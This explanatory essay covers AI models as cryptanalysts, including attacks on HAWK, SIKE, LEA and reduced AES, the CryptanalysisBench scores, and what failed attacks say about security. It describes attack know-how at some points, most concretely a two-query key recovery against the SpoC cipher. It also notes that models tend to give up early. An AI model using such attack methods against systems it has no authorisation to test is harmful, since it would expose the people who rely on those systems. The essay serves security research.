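Long survival does not guarantee that a scheme is secure. SIKE, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, reached the fourth round of NIST's competition before Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack in 2022. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that breaking it took an hour on a laptop.

HAWK, a digital signature scheme, had come through two rounds of expert review over two years when Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack, based on a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. The attack cut the work of recovering a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$ operations, a factor of about 67 million. According to *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026), the larger HAWK-512 was meant to have 128 bits of security and now has at most 108. The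 Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic's announcement of the attack.

*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* stresses that the attack on HAWK needed no fundamentally new mathematics and combined known tools more thoroughly than human reviewers had. The post argues that too few people have studied the hard problems that public-key cryptography relies on, even those behind older schemes such as RSA. Public-key schemes also need a mathematical structure that lets the key's owner reverse the encryption, and an attacker may be able to exploit that structure. Designers can make symmetric ciphers such as AES messy instead.

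The same issue arose for Kyber, which NIST standardized as ML-KEM. According to Kyber's official security analysis, quoted on the cr.yp.to blog (2026), the best known attacks on its underlying problem "do not make use of the structure in the lattice". In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on related problems that does use such structure. CIRG, the cryptographers' panel, explains that the computation this attack requires grows much more slowly with one of the size parameters than people had expected. Against the standards, it would still take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, much more than earlier attacks. ML-KEM therefore remains unbroken, but attackers' past failure to use the structure did not mean that it was useless to them.

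The objection is therefore partly right. Confidence in any cipher without a proof depends on who attacked it and how hard they tried, and some public schemes have had far less scrutiny than AES.

### AI systems as independent cryptanalysts

AI systems can now provide some of the missing scrutiny. They had no part in designing the schemes they attack, and they can write programs, solve equations and search for structure instead of training one fixed network.

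*CryptanalysisBench* contains 191 schemes. The 49 with known practical breaks test whether a model can carry out an attack. Fluri and colleagues had found no published attack on the other 142 that was practical enough to put them in the first group, so they also made three weakened versions of each. An attack counts only if the submitted program works again on freshly generated secrets.

| Model | Broken, of 49 with known practical breaks | Broken in at least one version, of the other 142 |
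|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 |

About 78% of each model's successes in the first group exploited the design, and the rest exploited coding errors. Some of the attacks may have come from memory, since all these breaks are public. The clearest new discovery was a break of the full version of SpoC, a cipher that scrambles an internal state containing the key. SpoC skips the initial scrambling when both the message and its accompanying data are empty. With two queries, an attacker can obtain the state after one scrambling, reverse it and read the key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 found this attack independently.

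The models also had clear limits in July 2026. Researchers had published an attack on the signature scheme AIMer after the models' training data ended. Several models recovered the secret when they could collect 25 or more encryptions of a certain kind, but none did so with 15 or 11, and none rediscovered the published method. Mythos Preview made an existing attack on seven-round AES 200 to 800 times faster, but the attacker still needs $2^{105}$ chosen messages. Encrypting them at a billion per second would take more than a quadrillion years.

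Language models have improved quickly at cryptography. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models from 2025 or earlier on cryptography questions, hacking challenges and proofs. The best model scored 234.8 out of 300, compared with 267.0 for human experts. Anthropic writes that a year before its attacks on HAWK and AES, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

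Mythos Preview's attacks on HAWK and reduced AES each cost about $100,000. The person directing the HAWK work was not an expert in lattice cryptography, and finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours. A practical attack like this is easy to check by running it. The AES attack is too expensive to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

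### What happens to an old null result?

The 49 schemes with known breaks also provide a way of measuring how much an attacker's failure means. All of them are insecure, so an attacker that fails to break most of them would also miss many weaknesses elsewhere. If a secure scheme always passes, the share of these schemes that an attacker misses gives the likelihood ratio for a pass:

| Attacker | Time per scheme | Broken schemes missed | Likelihood ratio |
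|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 hours | 49 of 49 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 hours | 40 of 49 | 1.2 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2 hours | 7 of 49 | 7 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 16 hours | 2 of 49 | 24.5 |

Surviving attacks by Haiku 4.5 is no evidence that a scheme is secure. Surviving Mythos 5 for 16 hours is much better evidence, though probably weaker than the last row suggests, because a new scheme may have subtler flaws than these 49 and the model may have remembered some published attacks.

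A weak attacker's past failure to break a system was always weak evidence of security, and stronger attackers make that easier to see. They also undermine the separate claim that an attack would cost too much. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt existing software and factored RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, in ten days with about 30 GPU-years of computation. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November the agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit RSA, but that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

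Published safety margins can shrink just as quickly. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, needed $2^{98}$ pairs of messages. Mythos Preview developed an attack that needs fewer than $2^{30}$ messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The complete cipher has 24 rounds and remains unbroken, but its designers can no longer cite the $2^{98}$ figure for 13 rounds as part of its safety margin.

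The consequences are more serious for learned ciphers because few people have ever attacked them. An attacker can now assign a program to analyze an obscure system, so its designer can no longer rely on the hope that no expert will spend weeks on it. Anyone who relies on an old test should therefore repeat it with current models.

A failed attack is also stronger evidence of security when the attacker is more capable. Aumasson suggests that Mythos Preview's failure to find a stronger attack on AES may matter more than the attack it found. Anthropic's November research found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the theoretical basis for those systems. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that they are secure against quantum computers.

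CIRG also asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each system. Without those details, a null result may mean only that the model made little effort. Claude found nothing in Anthropic's first runs on AES, but it had assumed that nobody could improve on the known attacks. It looked for new ideas only after a researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems too early.
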